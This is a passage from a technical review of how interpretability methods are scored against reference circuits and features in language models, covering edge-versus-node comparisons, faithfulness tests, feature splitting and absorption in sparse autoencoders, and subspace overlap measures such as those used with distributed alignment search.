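Haider and colleagues converted circuits in both directions to compare their node circuits with edge circuits from other methods. To get nodes from an edge circuit, they used the any-part rule, keeping a node if the circuit had any edge into or out of it. For attention components, they also required the circuit to retain the value input. To get edges from their own circuits, they assumed the remaining nodes were fully connected.

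The second conversion is deliberately unfavourable to Haider and colleagues' own method, since it probably counts many edges that do nothing. The first is unfavourable to the other methods, because one surviving edge is enough to keep a whole MLP, with its thousands of neurons, in an edge circuit. EAP and Edge Pruning can't remove individual neurons, so their neuron figures repeat their head figures. On IOI, for example, Edge Pruning removed 43.05% of both heads and attention neurons. The large advantage that Haider and colleagues report in neurons removed therefore mostly reflects what each method can remove. The comparison of heads is more informative. On IOI, their method removed 76% of heads, compared with 19% for EAP and 43% for Edge Pruning.

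Searching several levels at once also gives testers a list of heads, which they can compare with a head-level reference without a merge rule. Haider and colleagues did not calculate precision or recall for IOI, but their results put limits on both. Their circuit keeps 34 of the 144 heads and removes all attention in several layers, including layers 6, 8 and 11. Six of the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' reference circuit are in those three layers. Haider and colleagues' circuit can therefore contain at most 20 reference heads, which limits recall to 20/26, or 0.77, and precision to 20/34, or 0.59. It still picks the right name on 96% of test prompts.

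The method identifies nodes but not which of them exchange information. Scoring it against a reference made of edges would still require a split rule, and the fully connected assumption would add every false edge between two correct nodes to the method's result.

### The same runs ranked by edges and by nodes

Changing the level of comparison can also change which method appears best. Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two methods that select nodes. Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) ranks components by a gradient-based estimate of their importance, and Subnetwork Probing (SP) learns a mask over components. To score these methods on edges, they counted every edge between two selected nodes as part of the recovered circuit.

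The table shows the AUROC at both levels. A search can aim to preserve either the model's whole output distribution, measured by KL divergence, or its score on the task, such as the logit difference for IOI.

| Task and objective | ACDC, edges | ACDC, nodes | HISP, edges | HISP, nodes | SP, edges | SP, nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, task score | 0.589 | 0.777 | 0.836 | 0.728 | 0.707 | 0.797 |
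| Greater-Than, task score | 0.461 | 0.766 | 0.706 | 0.631 | 0.812 | 0.811 |
| Docstring, task score | 0.972 | 0.938 | 0.821 | 0.889 | 0.942 | 0.941 |
| IOI, KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.880 | 0.789 | 0.668 | 0.823 | 0.842 |

On IOI with the task score, HISP leads by a wide margin on edges but comes last on nodes, while ACDC comes last on edges. On Greater-Than, ACDC does worse than chance on edges but reaches 0.766 on nodes. Someone choosing a method from the edge results alone would reject ACDC for both tasks, although it was reasonably good at finding the right components.

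The ranking does not always depend on the level. When the searches used KL divergence, ACDC came first, SP second and HISP third at both levels on all three language tasks. The reversal on IOI also disappeared when the searches substituted zeros instead of activations from other inputs, and HISP led at both levels.

Part of the difference arises because nodes with more edges count for more when scoring by edge. Suppose a reference has two nodes, one with nine outgoing edges and the other with one, and a method finds only the first node and its edges. Its recall is 9/10 by edge and 1/2 by node. The all-pairs split of the IOI reference also favours node methods, because one that selects the right heads returns all the edges between them, whereas ACDC removes any it finds unnecessary. This advantage can't fully explain HISP's lead, because SP's results went through the same conversion and scored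 lower.

The conversion can also put a node method at a disadvantage, because two nodes may both be important while the edge between them is not, and a method that scores only nodes cannot rank that edge correctly. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* points out this problem and tests versions of HISP and SP that score edges directly. On the two compiled Tracr models, these versions and ACDC all recovered the reference perfectly.

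That result also required a change to the reference. In the model that computes the proportion of "x" tokens, one edge carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Replacing its activation with one from another input (resampling) therefore has no effect, but replacing it with zeros destroys the information. The edge belongs in the reference if the test uses zeros but not if it uses resampling. Conmy and colleagues had included the edge and then searched with resampling, which caused some of the errors they recorded.

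### Running a circuit by its nodes or by its edges

Faithfulness tests involve the same choice of level. An edge circuit can be run in two ways, which Bayat Makou and colleagues call edge-level and source-level evaluation. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges in the circuit. Source-level evaluation applies the any-part rule, keeping all of a node's outgoing edges if the circuit includes at least one of them. If a circuit has one edge from each of three nodes, and each node has ten outgoing edges in the network, edge-level evaluation keeps 3 edges and source-level evaluation keeps 30.

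Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the difference on a copying task in five open Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. After a sequence such as A B C D … A B C, the model should produce D. The researchers ran ACDC on prompts built from words of different frequencies and kept the core of edges that appeared in every condition. Source-level evaluation, which runs the core by its nodes instead of its edges, raised the core's accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest, from about 12% to about 97%.

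The 85-point figure applies to this core, not to a complete ACDC circuit. The complete circuits for the same model averaged 88% accuracy at edge level, so source-level evaluation could add at most 12 points to that average. The core is an extreme case because it has few of the circuit's edges but many of its nodes (between 48% and 91% across the five models). Keeping every outgoing edge of those nodes restores many connections the core lacks. The finding matters most for claims that a small set of edges is sufficient for a task, since a source-level test can't support such claims.

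Source-level evaluation is appropriate when the circuit is a set of nodes, as in most InterpBench models. The IOI circuit is a harder case because Wang and colleagues specified connections between heads but obtained their score of 87% by ablating whole nodes. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* repeated the test but ablated edges, which is closer to their claim, and found a median score well over 100%.

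So the stricter test lowered accuracy in the Pythia experiment but raised the IOI score. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, and a missing edge usually makes a correct answer less likely. The logit difference used for IOI has no such limit, and cutting edges that feed the negative name movers can raise it, just as removing those heads did.

The paper lists six choices for an ablation test: whether to ablate nodes or edges, the granularity of the graph, the replacement value, the token positions, whether the test destroys or restores the original signal, and whether it acts on the circuit or on everything else. Each of the seven earlier studies in its survey used a different combination. For the IOI circuit, replacing activations with ones from other prompts gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, and ablating at every token position gave lower scores than ablating only where the circuit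 specified.

Whether a node test is more lenient than an edge test depends on the replacement values and the performance measure. Heimersheim and Janiak tested their docstring circuit by nodes, using activations from other prompts as replacement values. Switching to edges made the circuit look worse if the replacement values still came from other prompts, and better if they were averages.

The order of averaging also affects the score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 4, and the circuit's are 2 and 3. The averages are equal, so the circuit recovers 100% of the model's average logit difference. On the individual prompts it recovers 200% and 75%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first, which gave the IOI circuit a lower score than averaging the percentages would have. An average also doesn't show how much scores vary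 between prompts. The middle half of the IOI circuit's scores spanned up to 50 percentage points.

### When splitting a node makes a circuit minimal

A circuit should not include parts that the task doesn't need, and the test for this can also give different answers at different levels. Wang and colleagues call a circuit C minimal if, for every node v in it, there is some set K of other circuit nodes for which

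|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

is large, where F measures performance on the task and the backslash means "without". In words, each node must make a difference, either in the whole circuit or after the removal of some other nodes.

Niels and Iván, two participants in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars research training program, constructed a small counterexample. The model's output is the sum of the outputs of three nodes. Node A does the task perfectly by itself, the second node always outputs −1, and the third always outputs +1. Removing a node sets its output to zero, and F is 1 when the model's output is right and 0 when it is wrong. The two constants cancel, so removing both leaves the model's output unchanged, but removing only one makes it wrong.

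If the researcher treats the two constants as a single node O, removing O never changes F, so the full circuit correctly counts as not minimal. If the researcher splits O into −1 and +1, removing any one of −1, +1 or A reduces F from 1 to 0. Each node then passes the test, so the full circuit counts as minimal even though removing −1 and +1 together doesn't change F.

Niels and Iván also argue that extra detail can have the opposite effect. They add a node that sums −1 and +1 before passing the result on, and observe that removing this node alone changes nothing. However, the definition allows the tester to remove other nodes first. Once −1 is gone, removing the summing node eliminates the remaining +1 and raises F from 0 to 1, so the summing node passes the test.

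The first example shows how a fine-grained reference can distort a recovery score. If testers accept the three-node circuit as their reference because it passes the minimality test, a method that returns only A gets a recall of 1/3. If they first merge the constants into O, the test shows that O is unnecessary, the reference shrinks to A, and the same method gets a recall of 1. Niels and Iván recommend testing the removal of every subset of nodes, not just single nodes. This would show that the two constants are unnecessary, but a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets.

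## When one reference unit matches several recovered features

The architecture determines which channels or neurons belong to which head, so testers know which ones to merge. Dictionary features have no such built-in grouping, so testers have to infer which ones correspond to a variable in the reference circuit, such as the identity of the repeated name. They usually choose features that are active when the variable is active, or features that point in a similar direction.

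Often several features match one variable, or one feature matches several variables. A tester then has to decide whether the method found the variable, found part of it or missed it.

### A table of overlaps

Suppose testers label each of 200 tokens with the reference variable active on it and the recovered feature that is strongest on it. They then count how often each variable and feature occur together.

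| | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C | Feature D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable X | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Variable Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Variable Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

Variable X has a split error because three features share its 100 tokens. Y and Z have a merge error because feature D covers both.

The most generous way to score X is to take the union of its features, counting a token as covered if any of them is active. A, B and C together cover all 100 tokens, so recall is 1. Precision is also 1, because none of the three is active elsewhere. But a method could get the same scores by returning 100 features, each active on a different one of those tokens, and a researcher would learn almost nothing about X from them.

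One-to-one matching is much stricter because it pairs each variable with at most one feature, and each feature with at most one variable. It pairs X with feature A, so X's recall is 50/100 = 0.5, and B and C count as unmatched.

Pairing the largest overlaps first can miss the pairing with the highest total overlap. Suppose variable P overlaps feature 1 on 60 tokens and feature 2 on 50, while variable Q overlaps feature 1 on 55 and feature 2 on 10. If testers start with the largest overlap, they pair P with feature 1, which leaves Q with feature 2 and gives a total of 60 + 10 = 70. Pairing P with feature 2 and Q with feature 1 gives 50 + 55 = 105. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, always finds the pairing with the highest total. In the table above, it pairs X with A and Y with D, which leaves Z with nothing that overlaps it.

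Testers can also compare directions instead of active tokens. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two perpendicular vectors. The simplest rule matches each variable's reference direction to the feature with the highest cosine similarity and lets variables share a feature. This hides merge errors, since D could be the best match for both Y and Z. Matching each feature to its nearest variable instead hides duplicates.

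Cosine matching can also count a clean split as a miss. Suppose the direction of feature A is the sum of X's direction and a perpendicular component of equal length that is specific to A. Its cosine similarity with X is then 1/√2, or 0.71. If the specific component is 10% longer, the similarity falls to 0.67. The same is true of B and C, however many tokens each covers. With a threshold of 0.7, X would then count as missed even though the three features cover all its tokens.

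### Measuring splits and merges separately

Variation of information compares two ways of dividing the same items into groups. It is the sum of two conditional entropies, which separate the two kinds of error. One measures how uncertain an item's recovered group remains once its reference group is known, and the other measures the reverse. *A Graph Multi-separator Problem for Image Segmentation* (2023) credits the measure to Arabie and Boorman (1973) and Meilă (2007).

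Researchers who map brain tissue from microscope images have used it for years. Their software divides an image volume into segments that should each be one neuron, and it can either break a neuron into pieces or fuse two neurons together. *An Error Detection and Correction Framework for Connectomics* (2017) computes the two errors from a table of overlaps like the one above:

split error = −(1/N) Σ rᵢⱼ log(rᵢⱼ/pᵢ)

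merge error = −(1/N) Σ rᵢⱼ log(rᵢⱼ/qⱼ)

where rᵢⱼ is the overlap between reference unit i and recovered unit j, pᵢ is the total for the reference unit, qⱼ is the total for the recovered unit, and N is the total for the table. With logarithms to base 2, the errors are in bits.

For variable X alone, N is 100 and the split error is

−(0.5 log₂ 0.5 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) ≈ 1.49 bits.

The merge error is 0, because every token of A, B and C belongs to X. For Y and Z together, the split error is 0 and the merge error is 0.97 bits. The split error also depends on how evenly X's tokens are split. If one feature covered 98 of them and two others covered one each, the split error would be only 0.16 bits. The 100 single-token features, which scored perfectly under the union rule, would have a split error of 6.64 bits.

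Reporting the two errors separately shows how a change in method affects each. In *Learning and Segmenting Dense Voxel Embeddings for 3D Neuron Reconstruction* (2019), a step that joined fragments reduced the split error from 0.1025 to 0.0276, while the merge error rose only from 0.0163 to 0.0194. Researchers in that field have disagreed on how to weight the two. *Large-Scale Automatic Reconstruction of Neuronal Processes from Electron Microscopy Images* (2013) gives them equal weight, while *A Context-aware Delayed Agglomeration Framework for Electron Microscopy Segmentation* (2014) reports them separately because false merges are more harmful. False merges are probably more harmful for dictionary features too, because a researcher can group the parts of a split variable, but no grouping will separate two variables that share a feature.

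InterpBench and MIB, the circuit benchmarks described earlier, don't use variation of information. They score nodes or edges that both circuits share, so there has been little need for it. Applying it to dictionary features would also require changes, because it assumes that each token belongs to exactly one recovered unit, while autoencoders for GPT-2 small typically have around 40 features active at once. Keeping only the strongest feature, as in the table, satisfies that assumption but discards the rest.

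Gaps are another difficulty. Suppose feature C doesn't exist, so no feature is active on 20 of X's tokens. If testers put those tokens in a "no feature" group, the split error for X is still 1.49 bits, as though the gap were a third feature. If they also added 900 tokens on which neither X nor any feature is active, the "no feature" group would mix tokens with and without X, producing a merge error of 0.14 bits. However, the split error would fall to 0.15 bits, because X would account for only a tenth of the tokens. The scoring rule therefore has to specify which tokens to use, and testers have to report recall alongside the two errors.

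### Feature splitting and feature absorption

Feature splitting, where one feature becomes several in a larger dictionary, is common. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, cite an early example from 2023, when researchers found a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text. In a larger dictionary, that feature split into three, for letters, digits and encoded plain text.

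In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied it using the first letter of a word as the reference variable, because the right answer is known. They prompted Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, with a few worked examples and then a new word. At that word, they compared two detectors for each letter. One was a probe, a classifier trained on the model's activations with the correct labels. The other was the best-matching feature from Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders, in dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features.

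For the letter L, one layer 0 dictionary had two features that matched the probe, one for words starting with lowercase "l" and one for words starting with uppercase "L". To detect such splits, Chanin and colleagues trained probes that could use only k features and increased k from 1 to 15. They scored each probe by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If an additional feature raised F1 by more than 0.03, they counted it as part of a split. For L, the second feature raised F1 by about 0.08 and each later one by less than 0.01, so the result doesn't depend much on the exact threshold.

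Like the union rule, this procedure combines features, but it stops when a new one no longer makes a noticeable difference. Most of the single-token features from the earlier example would fail that test.

Other cases were less benign. In a layer 3 dictionary, feature 6510 seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short". Feature 1085 was active on "short" and its variants. Its cosine similarity with the "starts with S" probe was only 0.12, about a fifth of feature 6510's, but its activation on "short" was about five times feature 6510's normal activation on the words it detects. It therefore added about as much of the "starts with S" direction as feature 6510 normally does.

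Chanin and colleagues tested whether the model relied on this. Removing feature 1085 greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, while removing any other feature had little effect. When they first deleted the "starts with S" component from feature 1085, removing the rest of it no longer affected that preference. They call this feature absorption. The specific feature has taken over part of the general one, which leaves the general one with an exception that can't be predicted from its usual behaviour.

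They traced the cause to autoencoder training, which rewards reconstructing activations with as little feature activity as possible. The word "short" always starts with S, so one feature that carries both pieces of information can replace two. In a toy model with four true features, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. But when feature 1 could occur only alongside feature 0, the learned detector for feature 0 stopped responding whenever feature 1 was present.

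They also proved that absorption reduces the training loss in this situation. Let p₁₁ be the probability that both true features are present, p₁₀ the probability that only the general one is, and δ the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Reconstruction is perfect for every δ, while the penalty on activity is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

which falls as δ rises. In the toy model, p₁₁ is 0.05 and p₁₀ is 0.20, so complete absorption reduces the penalty from 0.30 to 0.25. It also reduces the recall of the general detector from 1 to 0.20/0.25 = 0.8.

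Absorption can be partial. When the toy model's feature 0 varied in strength, its detector usually still responded to the combination, but weakly. A test that counts any activity above zero would then show no gap.

To measure how often absorption happens in language models, Chanin and colleagues used the following procedure for each letter:

1. They found the main feature, or the set of split features, with the k-feature probes.
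2. They collected the words that the full probe classified correctly but on which none of those features was active.
3. They estimated the effect of removing each active feature on those words.
4. They counted an absorption if the most influential feature had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and an effect at least 1.0 larger than that of the runner-up.

The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of words the full probe correctly identified. Absorption occurred in every language-model autoencoder tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer features active at once. The measure probably underestimates absorption because it doesn't count partial absorption or cases where several features together absorb the general one. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because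 by then the model has moved the letter information to another token position.

None of the scores in the previous sections reliably distinguishes absorption from a clean split. Suppose "starts with S" is active on 100 tokens, the main feature covers 80 of them, and 20 word-specific features cover one each. The split error is 1.59 bits, close to the 1.49 bits for variable X. The union of all 21 features has a recall of 1, as does the union of the features for X. One-to-one matching gives absorption a higher score, with a recall of 0.8 compared with 0.5 for X. Chanin and colleagues' procedure can separate the two cases, because each word-specific feature improves the probe too little to count as part of a split.

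### Dictionaries of different sizes

If a larger dictionary only split the features of a smaller one, testers could use the smaller dictionary as a coarse reference and merge the larger one's features to match it. Leask and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries only split features, using eight autoencoders with between 768 and 98,304 features, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small.

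Their method, called stitching, adds a feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rises, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, and the added feature duplicates it. Testing every combination would take too long, so they used cosine similarity as a shortcut. For GPT-2 small, features whose similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, and they classified these as new. They used 0.4 for two Gemma Scope dictionaries, so the threshold does not carry over between models.

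By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary were new relative to the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterparts in the smaller dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. When that feature was active, the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, about twice the larger dictionary's rise. If the larger dictionary were the reference and the smaller one a method's output, recall at the 0.7 threshold could be at most 879/1,536, or 0.57. The method would have missed real information that no rule for combining splits could recover.

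The remaining features didn't form neat groups either. Leask and colleagues linked features across the two dictionaries whenever their similarity exceeded the threshold, then swapped each connected group as a whole. Some groups were simple splits, but in others a feature from the larger dictionary was linked to several features in the smaller one.

Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, for three colours and three shapes, and use two of them for each object. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination such as "blue square", and use only one per object. Training favours the nine because fewer are active for each object, even though they add no information.

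The scoring rules give very different results for such a dictionary when the six simple features are the reference. The three "blue" combinations together are active exactly when "blue" is, and the same holds for the other colours and shapes, so the union rule gives all six a perfect score. But if the simple features' directions are perpendicular and equally long, each combination has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with its colour and its shape. One-to-one matching by cosine then gives an average of 0.71 and leaves three of the nine combinations unmatched.

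Leask and colleagues tested whether real features are combinations like these by training a second autoencoder on the directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary. It rebuilt each direction from about four of 2,304 simpler ones and explained 55% of the variance. For example, a feature for Albert Einstein decomposed into directions for science, famous people, Germany and several others. Given descriptions of a feature's components, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The simpler directions also resembled the features of a smaller dictionary trained directly on the model.

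Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a unique and complete set of indivisible features, and recommend choosing a size to suit the task. Their evidence comes from two fairly small models, and almost half the variance in the directions remained unexplained. Their finding is still a strong reason not to treat any one dictionary as the correct reference and score others against it.

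### Supervised features for the IOI task

Researchers can avoid this problem on IOI because Wang and colleagues' analysis identifies the information the model needs. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) used three attributes of each prompt: the indirect object's name, the subject's name, and which of the two comes first. They built a dictionary with one feature for each value of each attribute. For instance, the feature for "the subject is John" is the average activation over prompts with that subject, minus the average over all prompts.

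Such a supervised dictionary describes each activation with only three features. To change an attribute, a researcher subtracts one feature and adds another. Makelov and colleagues compared these edits with swapping in an activation from a prompt that has the desired attribute. The two methods gave the same prediction more than 80% of the time. This shows that the supervised features are a sound reference for the task, which testers can't usually establish for human-chosen concepts.

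They then scored ordinary autoencoders against this reference in two ways that allow for mismatched units. One test measures how well an autoencoder's features can change an attribute, without requiring anyone to interpret them first. For each prompt, an algorithm searches for up to two, four or six features to remove or add that bring the activation as close as possible to the target. A variable split across several features can therefore get full credit for control, but it takes more edits.

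Autoencoders trained on IOI prompts could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the indirect object, but they needed more features than the supervised dictionary. Autoencoders trained on general web text often needed 32 or more features. They did about as well as a control autoencoder with fixed random directions, though the control had been trained on IOI prompts. By this test, the web-text autoencoders gave little useful control over the variables in the reference circuit.

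In the other test, which is about meaning, Makelov and colleagues compared each feature with attribute values, with combinations such as "the subject is John and comes first", and with unions of up to ten names (30 for the web-text autoencoders). They assigned each feature the description with the highest F1. A feature that is active for exactly eight names could score 1, even though it merges eight units of the reference. The limit on the size of the union matters because a feature always matches a long enough list of the cases in which it is active.

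Many features scored well on this test, including features from the web-text autoencoders, and their descriptions agreed with the known roles of the heads. Keeping only the features with an F1 of at least 0.6 often preserved much of the model's performance. So the features captured meaningful parts of the computation, even where they worked poorly for changing it.

Two failures stood out in the autoencoders trained on IOI prompts. In over-splitting, an attribute with only two values, such as the order of the names, was split into many features with no clear interpretation. In feature occlusion, the features for one variable were almost entirely missing. The queries of name mover head 10.0 carry both the indirect object and the subject, and removing either one changes the logit difference by about 0.5. Yet across a wide range of training settings, the autoencoders found features for many indirect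 objects but few subjects. Makelov and colleagues suggest that the indirect object's larger activations overshadow the subject's. Scoring with the union rule would avoid penalizing over-splitting but not occlusion, because the rule can only combine features that exist.

### Benchmarks with known features

InterpBench does not test whether an autoencoder can recover the variables in its circuits. Gupta and colleagues left this test out because their single-task models have too few features for superposition, in which a vector represents more features than it has dimensions. Recent benchmarks avoid the problem by generating artificial activations from a known list of features, without a language model.

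The largest of these is in *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026). It has 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions, and 10,880 of them form trees in which a child can be active only if its parent is. The recommended autoencoder has 4,096 features, because real dictionaries are also thought to have fewer features than the model.

The benchmark scores the result in three main ways, none of which adds up the parts of a split. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs learned and true directions one to one with the Hungarian algorithm and averages their cosine similarities:

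MCC = (1/min(L, N)) Σ |wⱼ · dᵢ|

where L and N are the numbers of learned and true features, wⱼ and dᵢ are their directions, scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over matched pairs. Uniqueness is the number of different true features that appear as someone's best match, divided by L. F1 treats each learned feature as a detector of its best match and averages the results.

If A, B and C were the only learned features and X the only true one, uniqueness would be 1/3. The F1 scores of A, B and C would be 0.67, 0.46 and 0.33, an average of 0.49. MCC would be the highest of the three cosine similarities, because it matches only min(3, 1) = 1 pair and does not penalize the two unmatched features. In the benchmark, the dictionary is smaller than the list of true features, so MCC matches every learned feature to a different true feature. If two learned features share the same best match, one of them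 gets a worse match instead.

These rules penalise a split only if the pieces are finer than anything in the reference. If an autoencoder learns "golden retriever" and "poodle", and the reference has both of those and their parent "dog", each child can match its own true feature.

No design that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested came close to perfect recovery. The best average F1 was about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for probes trained with labels. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more severe failure on a different synthetic test, with 3,200 true features in 100 dimensions and a dictionary of the same size. Three types of autoencoder explained between 67% and 73% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the true features. A fourth type recovered nearly all of them in one version of the data. The test matched each true feature to its nearest learned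 direction, even if another feature had the same match, so a strict pairing rule can't explain the poor results. A random direction in 100 dimensions has a cosine similarity of roughly 0.35 with the nearest of 3,200 others, so similarities that low on such a test are not evidence of recovery.

A follow-up study, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), allows that a human concept may be coarser than the model's own features. Its example is that "is letter L" might really be "is capital L or lowercase L" inside a model. The study therefore includes tasks that combine two or three true features with "and" and "or", alongside tasks that ask whether a single true feature is active. Probes then predict the answer from the best 1, 4 or 16 learned features. The table shows how well probe accuracy agreed with MCC in ranking 35 autoencoders, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0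 is none.

| What the task asks about | 1 feature | 4 features | 16 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| One true feature | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| A combination of two or three | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |

Allowing more features made the test a better guide to quality when the concept was a combination, but 16 was too many when the concept was a single true feature. Almost every autoencoder then scored above 0.99, although their MCC values ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, because a probe can combine 16 features into a correct answer even when the dictionary is poor. How much splitting to allow therefore depends on how coarse the reference is, which testers know in a synthetic benchmark but usually not in a language model.

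### Should a split get full credit?

The argument for full credit is that the reference may be less accurate than the recovered features. Chanin and colleagues don't regard the uppercase and lowercase L features as a problem, since both are easy to identify and a researcher might prefer either version. Human references for language models are often coarse because of the tools or concepts available at the time. For example, the IOI reference has one entry for an S-inhibition head that carries two separate signals. A method that found a feature for each signal would give more detail than the reference, but one-to-one matching would count one of the two features as wrong.

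In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) propose a stricter ideal, a one-to-one match between concepts and features. They count several features for one concept as redundancy, and several concepts in one feature as a failure of monosemanticity (having a single meaning). An explanation that divides a concept's influence among many near-copies is hard to read and can make each copy look unimportant. Zhang and Wang found that the features contributing most to a model's activations tended to be more redundant and less interpretable than the rest. Averages that weight all features equally can hide this pattern.

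Zhang and Wang's ideal of one feature per concept depends on first fixing the set of concepts at a stated level of detail. They acknowledge that for a real language model nobody has a complete list of the concepts or of how they relate to features. We therefore can't use the ideal to decide whether "starts with L" is one concept or two. But two features that point in nearly the same direction and respond to the same inputs are a real fault, because no finer concept would explain the difference between them.

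Using finer units can also change how consistent a circuit is across examples and how specific it is to its task, and a match with the reference measures neither. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, from five language models. With one search method, a median of 88.6% of a circuit's heads and MLPs appeared in the circuits for at least half of the examples. For individual neurons, the median was 3.9%. But removing a task's neuron circuit harmed that task far more than removing another task's neuron circuit did, which was not true of circuits made of heads and MLPs. If dictionary features behave like neurons, a reference built from one set of prompts may omit features that matter on another, and a method that found those features would lose precision.

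A split deserves full credit when its parts together play the same role as the reference variable, which testers can check directly with three tests. First, the parts should together be active wherever the variable is, which rules out gaps and occlusion. Second, each part should make a noticeable difference to a probe, as the two L features do, so that a researcher could find it without already knowing the exceptions. The third test is causal, and it requires that changing the parts together has the same effect on the model as changing the variable. The uppercase and lowercase L features pass the first two tests on Chanin and colleagues' evidence, while "starts with S" fails the second because of "short". Makelov and colleagues' editing test can serve as the third, and the number of edits it needs is a natural measure of how much extra work the split creates.

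## Comparing subspaces with whole components

Unlike a set of heads, neurons or dictionary features, a subspace has no natural parts to count. In GPT-2 small, one head may pass information to another along a single direction that mixes all 64 of the first head's channels. The merge rules for channels don't apply to such a direction because it doesn't contain any whole channel. If the reference lists the head and a method returns the direction, or vice versa, testers need to measure how much the two subspaces overlap.

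### Measuring the overlap

The usual tool is the projection matrix P_A, which maps every vector to the closest vector in the subspace A. For a single direction, written as a column a of length 1, it is aaᵀ. For several perpendicular directions, it is the sum of their matrices. The trace of a matrix, written tr, is the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace of P_A P_B is 0 when A and B are perpendicular, and equals the dimension of A when B contains A. For a reference subspace R and a recovered subspace M,

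recall = tr(P_R P_M) / dim R

precision = tr(P_R P_M) / dim M

For two single directions, the trace is the square of their cosine similarity, so the trace is 0.5 when they are 45 degrees apart. The table applies the formulas to a 64-dimensional head.

| Reference | Recovered | Trace | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction | A direction at 45 degrees to it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One direction | The whole head | 1 | 1 | 1/64 |
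| One direction | A random half of the head (32 dimensions) | 0.5 on average | 0.5 | 1/64 |
| The whole head | One direction | 1 | 1/64 | 1 |

A method that returns the whole head always has a recall of 1, and only its low precision shows how broad the answer is. A random k-dimensional subspace of a 64-dimensional head has an average recall of k/64, so testers should report that chance level beside the recall.

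If the reference names a whole 64-dimensional head, a method that returns only the one direction the head uses has a recall of 1/64. Precision is more useful here because it measures how much of the subspace lies in the right head. It also works for a direction spread across several heads. If 50% of a direction's squared length lies in head 8.6, 30% in head 8.10 and 20% in other heads, its precision against a reference made up of heads 8.6 and 8.10 is 0.8.

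### Learning a subspace from behaviour

Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a widely used method for finding such subspaces. Researchers first write down a causal model of the task, with variables such as whether the repeated name comes first or second in the sentence. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as a form of activation patching in a transformed basis. DAS rotates the activation vector, assigns some of the rotated dimensions to a variable, and replaces their values with those from another input. Training adjusts the rotation, but not the network, to make the output match the causal model's prediction. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of new cases in which the two match.

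Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used DAS to look for the name-position signal in the IOI task. They learned one direction in each of two places in layer 8 of GPT-2 small, between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. One was in the residual stream, where the S-inhibition heads write the signal, and the other was in the hidden neurons of the MLP, which the original circuit analysis had not found important.

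The residual direction was checked against an independently calculated one, the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other. The two had a cosine similarity of 0.78, or an overlap (squared cosine) of 0.61. Two random directions in the 768-dimensional stream would have an average overlap of about 0.001.

The next table shows the effect of patching each direction, the part of it that later components can read, and the whole activation vector. A 100% drop in the logit difference removes the model's average preference for the right name, and a larger drop reverses it.

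| Patched | Drop in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Readable part of the MLP direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Readable part of the residual direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP layer slightly increased the model's preference for the right name, but patching one direction inside the layer removed almost half of that preference. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

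The explanation involves a disconnected direction, which varies with the input but cannot affect the output, and a dormant direction, which can affect the output but hardly varies with the input. The MLP has many disconnected directions because its 3,072 hidden neurons write to a stream of only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space cannot affect the output. Patching along a mixture of the two directions transfers the variation in the disconnected direction to the dormant one, which activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

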